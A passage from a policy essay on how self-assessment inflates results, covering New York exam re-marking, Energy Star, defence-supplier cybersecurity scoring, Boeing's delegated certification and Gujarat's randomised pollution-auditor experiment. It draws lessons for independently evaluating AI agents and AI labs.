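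Dee, Jacob and McCrary declined to call the pattern definitive evidence of cheating, because teachers may not have realised what they were doing. A state working group also found no evidence of widespread cheating, according to *State takes steps to improve test integrity* (Saunders, 2011), an article in a teachers' union magazine. In Moore and colleagues' valuation experiment, advisers stayed biased even when they were paid a flat fee. A vendor's evaluators may therefore give generous scores even on a fixed salary if they want their colleagues' product to succeed.

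Evidence from other places is mixed. *Assessments in Education* (2022) explains that teachers in Sweden mainly raised the scores of pupils who had done worse than their earlier results predicted, as if correcting for a bad day. But Swedish schools also had a reason to want high grades, which attract future pupils. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt found test manipulation in about 5% of elementary classrooms, and it responded strongly to small changes in incentives. The New York results therefore show only that score inflation can be widespread without money or targets as incentives, not that these never matter.

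### Ending re-marking, then moving the papers

The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the inflation in February 2011. In May, the state's Board of Regents told schools to stop re-marking papers that had narrowly failed, and the instructions for the June exams banned re-marking written answers in any subject. The New York City Independent Budget Office describes the concern as friendly "home-team" scoring.

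In October, the board also decided to bar teachers from marking their own pupils' exams, starting in the 2012–13 school year. New York City went further and sent papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them. It tried this at 164 of its 330 high schools in June 2012 and extended it to all of them by June 2013.

The results below cover only the pass mark of 65, so the 2010 figures are higher than the earlier average for both pass marks:

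| June exams | Pilot schools: near-threshold scores inflated | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010: own school marks, re-marking allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011: own school marks, no re-marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012: only pilot schools' papers marked elsewhere | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013: all papers marked elsewhere | 0.6% | 1.4% |

Score inflation fell by more than three quarters when the state banned re-marking. But the ban applied everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group, and it came three months after the newspaper story. Some of the fall may be due to that story, which showed teachers that outsiders could spot inflated scores.

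The evidence for central marking is stronger because half the schools had not yet adopted it in 2012 and can be compared with the pilot schools. Inflation fell by 16.8 percentage points at the pilot schools and by 0.7 points at the others, so central marking seems to have reduced it by about 16 points. The city did not choose the pilot schools at random, but their earlier exam results were similar to those of the other schools. It is unclear whether central marking would have been enough by itself, because Dee and colleagues never observed it while re-marking was still allowed.

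Their results also don't show whether the state's weaker rule worked. According to *Regents grading accuracy questioned*, an article in the student newspaper The Classic, most schools outside the city kept marking their own papers but swapped them between teachers. This may have changed little, because even before the reforms the marker was not always the pupil's own teacher. A vendor that gives scoring to a separate team in the same company has made a change more like the state's than the city's.

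Some teachers objected to the reforms. In *If I Don't Grade My Students' Regents Exams, Who Will?*, Lazar (2011) argued that the ban was a reaction to a relatively small problem and would hurt many pupils. The problem was larger than Lazar suggested, but outside markers can make mistakes too. The Classic reports that after the number of pupils reaching the top level in English fell at Townsend Harris, a city high school, the city and state refused all but one of the requests to review doubtful marks. The marks may have been right, but independent marking doesn't let pupils contest a score if almost nobody can get it reviewed.

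### What pupils gained and lost

Dee and colleagues used the reforms to estimate what inflated scores had done for pupils. They compared pupils near the pass mark with those who scored higher, before and after the changes. The pupils near the pass mark became 27.2 percentage points less likely to pass at the first attempt and 4.6 points less likely to graduate. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect on a pupil whose result changed:

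4.6 ÷ 27.2 ≈ 0.17.

About one in six pupils who would have received an inflated pass failed to graduate because they did not get one. Most of the others either retook the exam and passed or would not have graduated anyway.

Inflation also reduced the share of pupils who took the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 percentage points, probably because pupils who had barely passed algebra never had to learn it properly. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 5.1 points. An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by an estimated 21% in the published version of the paper, down from 27% in the 2016 version.

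Studies elsewhere also found both benefits and harms. Romania reduced exam fraud by installing cameras, but fewer poor pupils then went to college. Correcting inflated scores can therefore hurt people who depended on them. In the United States, pupils from middle schools where cheating had occurred were more likely to drop out of high school.

### Reviews that can only raise a score

A review that covers only narrow failures raises the pass rate even if every marker is honest. Suppose 100 pupils deserve to pass narrowly and another 100 deserve to fail narrowly. Each marker independently gets one paper in five wrong:

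| Review rule | Wrong passes | Wrong failures | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Second marker for failures only | 36 | 4 | 132 |
| Second marker for all, third if they disagree | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Under the second rule, 80 of the undeserving pupils fail at first, but the second marker wrongly passes 16 of them. The second marker also correctly passes 16 of the 20 deserving pupils who failed at first. There are still 40 mistakes, but nearly all of them are now in the pupil's favour. Checking every paper near the pass mark would halve the mistakes without changing the pass rate.

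In New York, deliberate or unconscious leniency added to this effect. The re-marking rule can't have been the only cause, because it formally covered only maths and science, and inflation was somewhat higher in English and history, though Dee and colleagues suggest that the rule may have influenced how schools marked other subjects. State officials Grey and Slentz (2011) also wrote in *Proposals to improve integrity of the State's tests* that re-marking may have contributed to the surplus of scores around the pass marks.

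Disputes over AI agents can have the same flaw, because a client has a reason to challenge only the resolutions it paid for, just as vendors in G2's tests have a reason to report only the setup errors that hurt them. A reviewer should also check a random sample of the unchallenged cases without seeing the original score. Dee, Jacob and McCrary suggested hiding the pass mark as well, by having schools report only raw points, which the state would convert later. An AI judge could likewise score each criterion without knowing the weights or the pass mark.

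Under the New York State Board of Regents' appeal rules, pupils who failed an exam could also ask for an exemption from the graduation requirement if they had good attendance, a passing average in the course and a teacher's recommendation. A committee of three teachers and two administrators considered the request. Although the committee came from the pupil's own school, it made the decision openly and did not change the failing score. A client that decides to accept an agent's substandard work could do the same by recording both the failed score and its reason for making an exception.

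## Manufacturers and contractors certifying themselves: appliances, defence suppliers and aircraft

An AI vendor that grades its own agent is more like a manufacturer that certifies its own product than like New York's teachers, who marked their pupils' work. The United States has allowed self-certification for household appliances, defence suppliers' computer security and parts of aircraft design. In each of these self-assessment regimes, the regulated party judges its own compliance with the rules. All three had well-documented failures that led to reforms, but nobody seems to have measured the effects of those reforms as carefully as Dee and colleagues did in New York.

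### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy jointly ran Energy Star, a labelling programme for energy-efficient products that began in 1992. By 2010 the label had appeared on more than 40,000 products from over 2,400 manufacturers (Waters, 2010, *Energy Star program is under fire*). The label was worth money because buyers of labelled products could get tax credits and rebates. For many products, the agencies relied on the manufacturer's own figures.

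The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested these controls between June 2009 and March 2010. Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010) describes how GAO investigators set up four fake companies with websites, each of which easily became an Energy Star partner. The companies then submitted 20 products that didn't exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and never replied about the other three. One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock a foot and a half high. The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products* reports that real companies tried to buy from the fake ones.

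GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) found that only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. The requirement worked for two, where Energy Star had chosen the verifying firm. The investigators got around it for the other two because nobody confirmed what they had submitted.

The test showed how easily a dishonest company could get the label, but not how many companies were dishonest. In 2009, the EPA's inspector general had published test results for 60 labelled products, 59 of which met the standard. Most manufacturers were apparently reporting accurate figures even though hardly anyone checked them. Competitors could buy an appliance and measure its electricity use, which gave manufacturers a reason to be careful.

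From January 2011, the EPA required manufacturers to have products tested in a recognised laboratory and certified by an outside body before they could use the Energy Star label. The certifiers also had to arrange new tests of at least a tenth of models each year. Manufacturers still paid the certifiers, and some could test products in their own laboratories under supervision.

These rules should stop anyone from certifying a fictitious product. GAO could have confirmed this by repeating its test, but no repeat seems to have been published. A repeat with even 20 more products would have been informative. If Energy Star had approved only five of them, chance alone would produce a difference that large between the two tests less than once in 200 times.

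The effect on real products would be much harder to detect because so few failed in 2009. If the reform halved the failure rate from 2% to 1%, researchers would need to test about 2,300 products from each period, before and after the reform, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The reform closed an obvious loophole, but there is no good estimate of how much more accurate it made the label.

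### How defence suppliers score their own security

About 200,000 companies supply the US Department of Defense. Many hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Since 2017, these companies have had to follow a security standard with 110 requirements, such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity as well as a password).

A supplier scores itself by starting at 110 and subtracting one, three or five points for each requirement it doesn't meet. With few exceptions, it gets no credit for meeting a requirement partially. An invented company that misses ten five-point requirements, ten three-point ones and 20 one-point ones would score

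110 − (10 × 5) − (10 × 3) − (20 × 1) = 10,

even though it meets 70 of the 110 requirements. The lowest possible score is −203. The supplier enters its score in a government database that defence officials can see but the public can't. DIBCAC (2020), the department's own assessment centre, calls a self-assessment "basic". It has more confidence in a score if government assessors review the supplier's documents, and most if they also watch the security measures in operation.

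Government auditors who visited suppliers found serious security gaps. In 2019, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* reported deficiencies at all nine contractors it assessed. Some had weak passwords or hadn't fixed known vulnerabilities. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* says a 2022 review found that all ten research contractors it covered were violating the standard.

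These results may be less bad than they sound. If a careful supplier has a 99% chance of meeting each of the 110 requirements, independently of the others, its chance of meeting them all is 0.99¹¹⁰, or 33%. Two thirds of such suppliers would have at least one violation. The samples were also small, and the 2019 audit came before suppliers had to file scores. The audits are good evidence that promises of full compliance were unreliable, but they don't show how much the average score was inflated.

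Defence suppliers have become less sure of their scores. In a 2026 survey for CyberSheath, which sells them compliance services, 65% were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that scores had reached a record high over the same period. MeriTalk reports that only 67% of respondents had submitted a score. Suppliers may have been inflating their scores, or they may have learned enough about the standard to doubt their earlier answers. CyberSheath benefits if suppliers feel they need help, so an independent survey would be more convincing.

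### An outside check suspended before it became compulsory

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether suppliers were meeting the security rules. After complaints about cost and complexity, it simplified the programme to three levels. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) sets out who was to assess each one:

| Level | Requirements | Assessor under the plan | Position since July 2026 |
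|---|---|---|---|
| 1: basic contract information | 15 | The supplier, every year | Unchanged |
| 2: controlled unclassified information | 110 | The supplier or, for defence-related information, a private assessor, every three years | Self-assessment, with some government checks |
| 3: the most critical of that information | 134 | The government, every three years | Certification requirement suspended |

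Phase I began on November 10, 2025, and relied on self-assessments. Phase II would have made private assessments a condition of many contracts a year later, but the department suspended it on July 13, 2026. According to Byte Back (2026), officials also told contracting staff to remove outside certification requirements from new solicitations and, at the next suitable opportunity, from existing contracts.

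Assessment capacity was a problem. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that the department expected 35% of suppliers to need a private assessment. That is about 70,000 companies, or 23,000 a year on a three-year cycle. The 92 assessment firms authorised by December 2025 would each have had to assess about 250 companies a year. The phased start would have reduced the load at first, but GAO found that the department had not documented how it would cope with a shortage.

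The Department of War's main argument was cost. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed CMMC for forcing innovative companies out of the defence market. CSIS separates the costs more carefully. An outside assessment would cost a small supplier about $102,000. The assessor would receive $31,000 of that, and most of the rest would go on the company's own preparation. The Small Business Administration's figure of up to $594,000 also includes fixing weak security, which suppliers' contracts already require them to do.

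The suspension therefore saves a small supplier with good security about $102,000. A supplier that falsely claims to meet the standard may save up to $594,000, because nobody is likely to make it fix its systems. Honest suppliers must then compete with companies that haven't paid for the same protection.

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also objected that certification checks security only at one moment, while threats keep changing. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). That is true, but it applies equally to the self-assessments that remain. Katie Arrington, who previously held the same post and led CMMC's early development, argued against loosening the standard (Arrington, 2026, *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*).

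The department had received more than 1,100 responses by August, and Davies said that over half favoured the pause. Many respondents would have had to pay for certification, so the responses aren't a neutral poll. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force outlined possible changes in late October, including clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards and a narrower restart of Phase II. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by a company that sells CMMC services, stresses that these were options and not approved changes.

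Outside certification would not have removed the conflict of interest, because suppliers choose and pay their assessors, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. The assessment firms must pass a government security assessment themselves, but a 2025 audit found that the department had not properly checked whether they met all the eligibility rules (Mondaq, *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting*). Suppliers can appeal against an assessment to the programme's accreditation body, but they have no reason to do so when the assessment is too generous.

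Nobody knows whether compulsory private assessments would have improved security. In 2021, GAO urged the department to plan how it would evaluate CMMC and to set outcome-based measures. If the department restarts Phase II, it could randomly choose which of 2,000 similar suppliers must get certified first. A year later, government assessors could score a sample of suppliers from both groups. Comparing the groups' scores would be more informative than counting reported breaches, since a company with poor security may not notice a break-in.

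### Making false scores expensive

The government can also sue suppliers that lie. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees can bring a case on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. An employee, unlike a visiting auditor, may have watched the company prepare the false claim.

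MORSE Corp, a defence contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired put the true score at −142, but MORSE didn't correct the record until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The company settled for $4.6 million in 2025, and its former head of security, who had brought the case, received $851,000. Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled for $875,000 after the government alleged that its score of 98 was for a fictitious computing environment. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* points out that in cases like these, suppliers can be liable for a false certification even if nobody breaches their systems. Settlements don't prove every allegation, but MORSE's 246-point gap is too large to come from a borderline judgement.

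How well this deters others depends on the chance of being caught. If a supplier could save $594,000 by lying and would pay $4.6 million if caught, lying loses money on average only if that chance is above 13%. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* counts seven cybersecurity settlements under the Act in 2025. About 74,000 suppliers handle information that requires Level 2. If one in 20 of them had knowingly filed a false score, fewer than one in 500 of those would have settled that year. The count comes from an anonymous website and cases take years, so this estimate is rough. Fear of prosecution or of losing future contracts may deter suppliers more than the expected fine does.

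Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, warn that the suspension may increase suppliers' legal risk. Companies must still declare that they comply, but many will now do so without an assessor who could catch errors. No study appears to have measured whether the threat of False Claims Act lawsuits has made suppliers' scores more accurate.

Such lawsuits would be less useful against an inflated AI resolution rate, because a vendor that counts correctly under its own published definition has made no false statement. They would be more useful if the vendor claimed that an independent reviewer had checked each result when none had.

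### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates more of its own job than the agencies behind Energy Star or CMMC did. It lets approved manufacturers set up units whose members approve work on its behalf, while the company continues to employ and pay them. For a new Boeing aircraft, the process works roughly like this:

1. Boeing submits plans explaining how it will show that each part of the design meets safety rules.
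2. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate to Boeing's unit.
3. Boeing's engineers carry out the tests and analyses, and members of the unit check the delegated ones for the FAA.
4. The FAA certifies the design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can issue or delegate.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to a 2020 timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

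According to the House transportation committee's final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020, Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". At least four members of the unit knew about this, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA.

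In 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system. They worried that calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. A unit member whose job was to represent the FAA agreed with the plan.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding unit members reported potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. This is stronger evidence of pressure than a few emails, although the survey can't show how many approvals changed as a result. An international review in 2019 also found signs of undue pressure and concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly.

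The FAA was also at fault. The House committee reported that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, so more government reviewers would have helped only if managers had listened to them.

Congress passed a reform law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA key safety information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf. Company managers who interfere with these engineers' work can face fines. The law also limits what the FAA can delegate before reviewing new and critical design features itself. The law restricts Boeing's influence over the people in the unit but doesn't end it, because Boeing still employs them.

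The best evidence on the results comes from an expert panel that the law required. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The panel's interviews, documents and surveys are evidence of a better structure, but they don't show how many more problems engineers now report to the FAA or whether the engineers' approvals have become more accurate.

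A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The failure was in the factory, not the certified design, so the accident is weak evidence of whether the reform improved design approvals. It made the FAA more cautious about Boeing's production.

The FAA withdrew only part of Boeing's delegated authority. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing's delegated unit kept working on designs, and the FAA renewed its authorisation for three years from June 2025. On September 29, 2025, the FAA returned part of the certificate work for both models to Boeing, under an arrangement in which the two would issue certificates in alternate weeks.

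This arrangement could help measure the effect of delegation. The FAA could inspect a random sample of aircraft from both sets of weeks, using inspectors who don't know who issued each certificate, and compare how many defects the FAA and Boeing had each missed. Boeing would know the schedule and might hold doubtful aircraft for its own weeks, so the FAA would need to assign aircraft at random for a fair test.

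### When self-assessment is defensible

Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than a visiting inspector could. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told senators that taking back delegated work would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Self-assessment is also quicker, since a company can check its work as it goes instead of waiting for an outsider. If a government requires outside checks before there are enough assessors, it can face the kind of shortage GAO warned about.

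Self-assessment is easiest to defend when someone else can readily detect a false result before it does much harm. An inefficient fridge wastes electricity, but a competitor or consumer group can measure its consumption and the owner can replace it. Outsiders can't easily test a defence supplier's network, and stolen designs can't be taken back. An aircraft's hidden flaw may become obvious only after a crash. AI laboratories' safety judgements are closer to the defence and aircraft cases, because a mistake could cause severe harm and outsiders need the company's cooperation to look for one.

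The rules can vary within one regime for the same reason. CMMC sensibly let suppliers with only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements, while planning outside checks for those with more sensitive data.

A client that can't rely on the vendor's grader can add covert tests at little cost. A retailer could have staff pose as customers in 100 conversations with its support agent, using problems whose correct answers it already knows. Some testers would leave without complaining after a wrong answer, and the retailer could check how many of those conversations the vendor counted as resolved. If the vendor counted 30 out of 40, its count would be seriously flawed, but the retailer would still need a random sample of real conversations to know how often customers leave that way.

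## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Until 2015, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year randomised experiment with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). At the time, they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

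### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Under the ordinary system, an auditor visited the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. Gujarat's High Court had ordered the scheme with several safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report.

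Judging by the price of audits, these safeguards didn't seem to be working. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the experiment, cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the samples for 24,000 rupees. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

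To find out how wrong the reports were, the researchers paid engineering colleges to recheck some factories, measuring the same pollutants at the same places without warning. These are the results for dust in chimney gases under the ordinary system:

| Reading compared with the legal limit | Auditors | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
| 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
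| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Like New York's exam scores, the auditors' readings clustered on the favourable side of a threshold, in this case just under the pollution limit. A factory, unlike a pupil, can aim for the limit by cleaning its smoke just enough, so the clustering alone wouldn't prove that auditors were lying. But far fewer of the rechecks fell in the same range, which rules out that explanation. Auditors probably preferred figures just under the limit because a very low reading might have attracted attention.

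### Four changes to the auditor's job

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
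2. **A fixed fee from a central pool.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees whatever it reported, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The money came from research funds.
3. **Rechecks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. **Accuracy pay, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

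To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the recheck from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided by the standard deviation of the rechecks. They then calculated

accuracy score = ½ × (average difference for water + average difference for air),

where zero means a perfect match. One weakness of this formula is that errors in opposite directions cancel out. An auditor who reported one water pollutant too low and another too high by the same number of standard deviations would appear to have measured both correctly.

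The parts of the reform support one another. If auditors were well paid but nobody rechecked their work, they could keep the fee and still accept a bribe from the factory. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would win more business despite the rechecks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

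### More honest reports and somewhat cleaner factories

Near the end of the second year, the researchers compared auditors' readings with rechecks in both groups. Across eight air and water pollutants, the shares of readings within the legal limit were approximately:

| | Auditors | Rechecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of rechecks.

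The same audit firms evidently reported more honestly when their incentives changed, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors joining the new scheme. In 2010, 15 of the 34 firms worked for factories in both groups. Across both years, the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new rules than at factories under the old ones.

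Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. The experimenters are affiliated with J-PAL, a research centre. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Its size is uncertain because a few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

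The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Pollution could fall without bringing many more readings within the limit because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and remained far above it. Biochemical oxygen demand, for example, measures water pollution by the amount of oxygen that waste uses up as it decays. The limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but rechecks of factories whose waste received no further treatment elsewhere averaged 191. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per litre, would still leave a factory with that average reading at nearly five times the limit.

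The dirtiest factories responded most because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Similarly, honest grading would probably improve AI agents only if clients or regulators acted on bad results.

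### What the experiment can't separate

Every factory under the new rules was subject to all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the changes separately, but they found two clues in the data.

Pollution readings under the new scheme had been falling during 2009, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old scheme when bonuses for accuracy began. This suggests the bonuses made auditors more honest. But all auditors in the scheme became eligible at once, so something else that changed at the start of 2010 could have contributed.

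The other clue is that audit firms with a recently rechecked reading became more accurate at factories under the old rules, probably because they realised that rechecks could happen there too. Higher income alone can't explain the results, since a firm working in both groups had the extra money whichever factory it was visiting.

The 80% reduction therefore belongs to the package. A government that adopts only random assignment has no good reason to expect the same result.

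### What Gujarat adopted and what it left out

The regulator's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, but the changes also needed the High Court's approval and didn't take effect until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and factories pay a fixed fee. J-PAL said in a press release, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), officials were still reviewing the reports themselves four years later and had not introduced on-site rechecks. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, suggests the reason could be a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Its account of the reform doesn't mention paying auditors for accuracy.

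Random assignment has lasted longer. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) records that the regulator was still using it for the 2020–21 audits.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment to find out whether auditors stayed honest. The closest thing to a later check is *Other important issues*, a chapter in a 2022 report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG). CAG examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found that their air pollution readings didn't match data from the regulator's inspections and automatic sensors. It doesn't say whether the auditors' figures were too low. It also looked at industries such as power and oil refining, whereas most factories in the experiment made textiles. The mismatch is a reason to worry that dropping the rechecks weakened the reform, but it can't show how much of the original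 gain survived.

The regulator would have struggled to do many rechecks itself. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of industrial permits it oversaw more than tripled, according to CAG, but the number of samples it analysed rose by only 25%. The audit reports weren't public, so residents and competitors couldn't look for suspicious readings either.

The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) issued an order under which it would pick auditors at random and pay them itself, but 3ie found that the board had made no changes by 2019. Unlike Gujarat, Odisha had no existing system of outside auditors to build on.

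In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that call for random assignment of auditors and leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also let auditors accept work directly from project owners. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) explains that companies can hire auditors this way to check their own compliance. If regulators came to rely on those audits, the old conflict of interest would return.

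### Cost, skill and other settings

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory, including spending on pollution control, and the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. The benefit estimate depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution, and the cost estimate leaves out some of the factories' running costs. Even if the benefits are several times the costs, the factories bear much of the cost while their neighbours get most of the benefit. The blogger gulzar05 (2017) argues that polluting industries have a strong interest in keeping the old system, and that pollution control is a marginal concern for most Indian state governments.

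Random assignment also doesn't make an auditor competent. Only six of the 26 reports that CAG examined estimated a plant's total air emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong because the auditors hadn't converted some readings to the right units. A company that chooses its own auditor may pick a lenient one, but it may also pick a specialist who understands its machinery.

Evidence from Italy suggests that auditors' independence and skill both matter. In 2011, Italy began assigning towns' financial auditors at random instead of letting mayors appoint them. Because towns switched at different times, *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't yet. Towns' budget balances and debt repayments improved after the switch, and the gains lasted. The gains were largest where mayors had been most likely to influence their auditors,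 and were also larger where auditors had more expertise.

The Italian result makes it more likely that random assignment would work elsewhere, although AI systems are much less standardized than towns' accounts. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping the same auditor for more than a year when learning a client's business takes a long time.

### What the same package would require for AI agents

Under the White House accord, AI companies will hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did before 2015. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies' commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Adopting Gujarat's reforms instead would first require a pool of qualified evaluators. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends letting a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or paying them from a central fund.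 It also recommends an oversight board to discipline auditors who break the rules.

The pool of evaluators would have to be fairly large. If it contained only four and two had conflicts of interest, a company would know it would get one of the other two and could offer both consulting work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes limits on such work and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. The fee would also have to cover computing and expert time, or evaluators would cut corners as Gujarat's auditors did. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that having a public body appoint private auditors could cause delays, which would matter when companies release new models every few weeks.

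The evaluator selected by the draw would also need access that the company can't refuse. India's new rules give government-assigned auditors the right to enter a site, take samples and see relevant documents. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests a similar approach for AI, in which outside auditors whom the developer didn't select get early access. For a customer service agent, the evaluator would need the full conversations and the client's records of refunds and repeat contacts.

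Repeat tests could be cleaner than in Gujarat, where a factory's emissions might change in the ten days before a recheck. An AI company can preserve the exact version that the first evaluator tested. Suppose the agent truly solves 70% of tasks and two evaluators each test it on 500 different tasks drawn at random from the same large set. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

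√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 points. A gap of more than about six points would be a good reason to investigate.

Paying for accuracy would be harder to copy. The engineering colleges used the same methods as the auditors, and the researchers treated the colleges' readings as the truth. In a test for dangerous abilities, a careful evaluator might find something that a second team missed. If pay depended on the two agreeing, that evaluator would lose money for doing better work. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. The body running an AI pool could occasionally assign evaluators a model in which it had secretly planted a flaw, and pay a bonus to those who found it.

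## Sellers measuring the improvement they sell: online advertising and home insulation

Duflo and colleagues could estimate how much Gujarat's new audit rules reduced pollution because 240 factories had stayed under the old ones. A client that buys an AI agent rarely has such a comparison group. It usually sees one figure from before the purchase and another from afterwards, and the vendor takes credit for the difference. Advertisers have the same problem in working out what their ads achieved, and economists have measured how large the errors can be.

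### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a retailer installs a support agent in early January, and the share of customers who have to write again within a week of asking for help falls from 26% in December to 20% in January. The agent may have helped, but the Christmas rush has also ended, so fewer parcels are late. OpenAI's claim about Presence's first ten days of improvement has the same weakness.

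Random assignment to a holdout group deals with this problem. Both groups face the same season and the same late parcels, so apart from chance they differ only in whether they get the agent. The estimate is

effect of the agent = average outcome with the agent − average outcome in the holdout group.

If 18% of customers with the agent write again and 20% of the holdout group do, the agent has reduced repeat contact by two percentage points.

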